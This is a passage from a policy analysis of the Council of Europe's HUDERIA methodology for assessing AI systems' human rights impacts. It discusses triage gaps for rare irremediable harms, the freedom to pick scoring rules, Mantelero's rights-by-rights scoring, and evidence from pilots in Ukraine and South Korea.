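Read literally, the "or" in "insignificant or unlikely" lets a team stop the assessment because a harm is unlikely, even if the harm is death. A rare but fatal error is also a serious potential impact, which would be a reason to continue, and the CAI does not explain which description takes precedence. A cautious team would continue, but a team short of time could cite the text to justify stopping.

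The migration agency's classifier would probably still get a full assessment, because triage sorts whole systems, not individual harms. The delays are probable and affect thousands of people, so the classifier would go on to the full assessment, where the team would also examine wrongful removal. The danger is greater when a system's only serious harm is rare. Suppose a prison service uses software to schedule medical appointments. It works well, but once in several years it could postpone an urgent appointment, and a prisoner could die. If the team rates this as unlikely and finds nothing else of concern, it can stop without consulting any prisoners or prison doctors.

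The team may also estimate the probability too low, because it often assumes that safeguards will work. In the migration case, wrongful removal gets a 1 for probability only if officers really check each application. The COBRA resources warn that people who supervise an AI system may rely on it too much, making their oversight "illusory". A team that stops at triage may never find out whether this is happening.

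In 2021, three years before the CAI adopted the Methodology, the non-profits Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked how anyone could know a system's human rights risks before a HUDERIA process had taken place. They raised the question in their advice to CAHAI, *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights*. COBRA partly addresses this problem by giving teams a structured first look at the risks. But a first look is least reliable for rare harms, which may not appear in the team's data or experience.

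The CAI does not prescribe one way of doing triage. The approaches it mentions include thresholds and scenarios. A team that works through a worst-case scenario is more likely to notice the prisoner's death than a team that compares one total score with a threshold.

### Counterweights in the text

The CAI's optional hint about grave harms to few people most directly addresses the risk of underrating such a harm. A team that followed the hint would not let the removal's low score for scope lower its place on the list.

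The zero questions protect in a different way because they concern the whole project. They cover existing tools, data and resources, how far the system will meet the deploying organisation's needs, whether its impacts will be equitable across the affected groups, and how people could misuse it or use it beyond its purpose.

For the migration agency, the comparison with existing tools and processes is the most useful, because it shows any extra risk that AI adds. If officers working without the classifier wrongly remove two people a year, and the agency expects five wrongful removals with it, the classifier would add three a year. That figure is easier to grasp than a score of 10 or 16, and it might persuade the agency to keep the old process. The classifier could also compare well, if it caught mistakes that tired officers make. But a team that has already dismissed wrongful removal as negligible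 will probably leave it out of the comparison.

HUDERIA also calls for iterative review, in which the team repeats its assessment until the system is retired. Reasons to reassess can include new data, design changes, security weaknesses, new laws, shifts in people's behaviour and events that have caused harm. The team chooses the triggers and timing. The monitoring plan comes out of the mitigation plan, the fourth element, so a team that stopped at triage might never plan any monitoring.

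Review after deployment comes too late for the first person who suffers an irremediable harm. It can still protect the next person, and it works better if the team watches for warnings. In the migration case, a court order that stops a removal at the last moment is one such warning, and the agency can learn from it before anyone is removed.

The COBRA resources suggest introducing a system gradually, or testing it on a limited group, to find problems before a wider launch. This limits how many people a harm can reach, but small trials rarely reveal rare harms. If a harm affects one person in 10,000, a trial with 500 people has about a 5% chance of revealing it, and by then someone in the trial has already suffered it. The migration agency could avoid harming people in a trial by running the classifier alongside its officers for a year without showing them the ratings, then checking where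 the two disagreed.

### Can a team judge its own system?

The people who use HUDERIA often want the system they are assessing to succeed. Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned in 2021 that organisations could use such assessments in bad faith to justify what they already planned to do. They wanted developers to submit assessments to a public body with the power to approve a product or demand changes. They also wanted published results, an appeals process and a right for civil society groups to contest the findings. They thought the severity ratings should come from the people whose rights are at stake or their representatives.

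The adopted Methodology contains milder versions of some of these ideas, but none lets an outsider change a rating. It recommends a multidisciplinary team whose members reflect on how their backgrounds limit what they notice, and it suggests bringing in outside experts and publishing findings where appropriate.

The freedom to choose a scoring rule makes the problem worse, because the CAI does not ask teams to choose it before they see the scores. Unless the government had already fixed a rule, an agency keen to launch its classifier could try all four rules in the table and report one that ranked wrongful removal second.

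The safeguard is still needed, although its absence from HUDERIA is understandable. Voluntary guidance cannot create a regulator or a right of appeal, and states that want either can legislate for it. The 2021 advice assumed that HUDERIA would have a legal basis, which it never got.

### Uncertainty and trade-offs

Another objection is that nobody can know in advance how reversible a harm will be. The migration agency, for example, may not know what happens to people after it removes them. Under a rule that the 2021 advice took from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, assessors should treat an impact as more severe when uncertainty makes it hard or impossible to assess.

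HUDERIA has no such rule for severity. The closest is an entry on new technology in the COBRA resources. It treats a technology with no track record in the same sector as a heightened risk that calls for extra controls, such as independent expert review. The precautionary rule would protect people better from unknown irremediable harms. But if a team applied it to every doubt, almost any new system would look severe, and the ratings would no longer help the team decide what to do first. The rule works best when the team can describe a specific irremediable outcome but cannot tell how likely it is.

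Teams may also trade people's rights for benefits to others. At triage, the team considers whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, and these can include social benefits beyond the system's main purpose. An agency could argue that faster decisions for thousands of applicants justify a small chance of a wrongful removal. To rule out part of this reasoning, Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law recommended that a system with unmitigated impacts on marginalised groups should not go ahead merely because it served the state's economic or political interests.

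The Methodology has a partial safeguard against such trade-offs. Besides weighing benefits and risks, the team considers whether using the system is incompatible with respect for human rights, and it must take legal obligations into account when it plans mitigation. The European Convention on Human Rights allows no exceptions to its ban on torture, so the agency in the migration case could not cite shorter queues to justify a removal that it knew carried a real risk of torture. The safeguard is weaker for rights that the law allows states to limit, where a modest benefit to many people could still outweigh a permanent harm to a few.

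### The case for flexibility

The CAI had good reasons not to impose one formula. It wrote HUDERIA for public authorities and companies in countries with different laws, and for systems ranging from a charity's chatbot to a national identity platform. A hospital may already have to follow medical safety rules, and a bank has its own rules on risk. The CAI wanted HUDERIA to work alongside these rules and technical standards, and a compulsory score could have clashed with them. Even Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which wanted binding requirements, thought assessments must adapt to their context and parts of the method should stay open.

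This is a strong argument against a universal formula but a weaker one against any minimum rule. The CAI could have advised teams to give written reasons before stopping at triage when an irremediable harm is possible. This would have suited almost any legal system and added little work, since most low-risk systems have no such harm to explain. The CAI would still have had to decide how grave a loss must be to count.

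### Scoring right by right

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, takes a more prescriptive approach. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the building blocks of a template for the assessments that Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires in certain cases. The assessor scores likelihood and severity separately for each right. Mantelero presents the template as a possible model for other national and international rules.

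Scoring each right separately makes it harder to hide a grave harm in an average. In the migration case, wrongful removal would be scored under the right to life and the ban on torture, and the delays mostly under family life. A low score for family life could not lower the score for the right to life.

An earlier version of the method, in Mantelero's 2022 book, includes the number of people at risk in likelihood, whereas HUDERIA includes it in severity. The assessor rates both probability and the number of people from 1 to 4, and a table converts each pair into a likelihood score between 1 and 15. With the illustrative scores used above, wrongful removal would get 1 and the delays 15. The small number of victims would no longer lower the removal's severity score, but it would keep its likelihood score at the minimum. If a team then multiplied likelihood by severity, removal would rank above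 the delays only if its severity score were more than 15 times theirs.

The Slovak research institute KInIT used the 2022 version to assess ALFIE, a platform that automates the building of machine-learning models. KInIT's *Výskumná správa o posúdení dopadu ALFIE Automl systému na ľudské práva* (2026) covers the rights to dignity, private and family life, data protection and non-discrimination. KInIT had already found shortcomings in the method but applied it unchanged. KInIT also leads the work on two of the platform's components, so it was partly assessing its own work, which the more prescriptive method did not prevent.

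### Evidence from use

There is little published evidence on how HUDERIA works in practice. The fullest account of a pilot comes from Ukraine, where the Ministry of Digital Transformation tried the method with companies in 2024 and 2025. David Leslie and Sofia Klymchuk, who describe the pilot in *From Treaty to Practice*, are both close to the subject. Leslie led the work on the original proposal, and Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister. The pilot began with a webinar in September 2024, two months before the CAI adopted the Methodology. Each company had a mentor with a legal focus. The products included a video analytics platform, tools for people managing autism or recovering from trauma, a fitness app and a system that fills in doctors' reports.

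The participants asked for basic human rights training, help with the EU's AI Act and more concrete examples for judging how severe a risk is for each group of people. The last request suggests that companies found severity hard to rate even with a mentor. Leslie and Klymchuk publish no ratings, so their account does not show how any company dealt with an irremediable harm. In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the services of its AI Sandbox, where developers can test their products.

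The pilot involved companies, not government agencies. In *HUDERIA Model as a Foundation for Shaping Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Policy in Ukraine*, Osmak (2026) finds that Ukraine's public administration still has no institutional system for assessing AI risks, and that researchers have hardly studied HUDERIA's use there.

A second pilot, in South Korea, dealt with a tool that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) combined HUDERIA with Z-Inspection, a process in which experts from several fields discuss an AI system's likely effects. One co-author is a Council of Europe official. After an open discussion, the human rights group used ChatGPT to draft a COBRA analysis from the COBRA resources, which the Council had not yet published. Members then reviewed the draft in small groups and agreed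 on the final points together.

The draft had plenty of content but needed significant revision to correct errors and fit the case. None of the members could explain the AI-generated points or felt responsible for them, which made the review harder. The final analysis noted that the effects could last for decades, that a risk profile could follow someone through life, and that insurers or employers might misuse the results. These points bear on reversibility, since nobody can replace their genome after a leak, but the group's list of risk factors has no rating for reversibility.

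Language models' weak results on human rights questions are another reason to check such drafts. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 on scenarios about the right to water, using questions reviewed by human rights professionals. No model's overall accuracy exceeded about 58%. On the questions with fixed answers, the models did worst at detecting whether someone had violated an obligation. The test did not cover reversibility, and newer models may do better, but if a model misses a violation, its draft will not include the resulting harm for the team to rate.

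The Council of Europe also runs training and feedback events. Its *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025) reports that about 90 officials, lawyers, technologists and civil society representatives attended the first HUDERIA Academy in Strasbourg in June 2025. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Academy* page, participants spend two days applying the method to a model case, which is deliberately generic so that nobody can link it to a particular country. The exercise can teach people the steps, but it cannot show whether their predictions about a real system come true.

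The HUDERIA Platform, planned for 20 to 25 technical experts, first met in the same week to discuss how practical the method is. The second meeting, in February 2026, covered the COBRA resources, complaints procedures and a planned online tool, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026). Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them use what they hear but not reveal who said it. As far as public records show, neither the Academy nor the Platform has published results. The Council of Europe has since invited local and regional authorities to examine their own use of AI in a HUDERIA Local Academy, with applications due by 15 July 2026.
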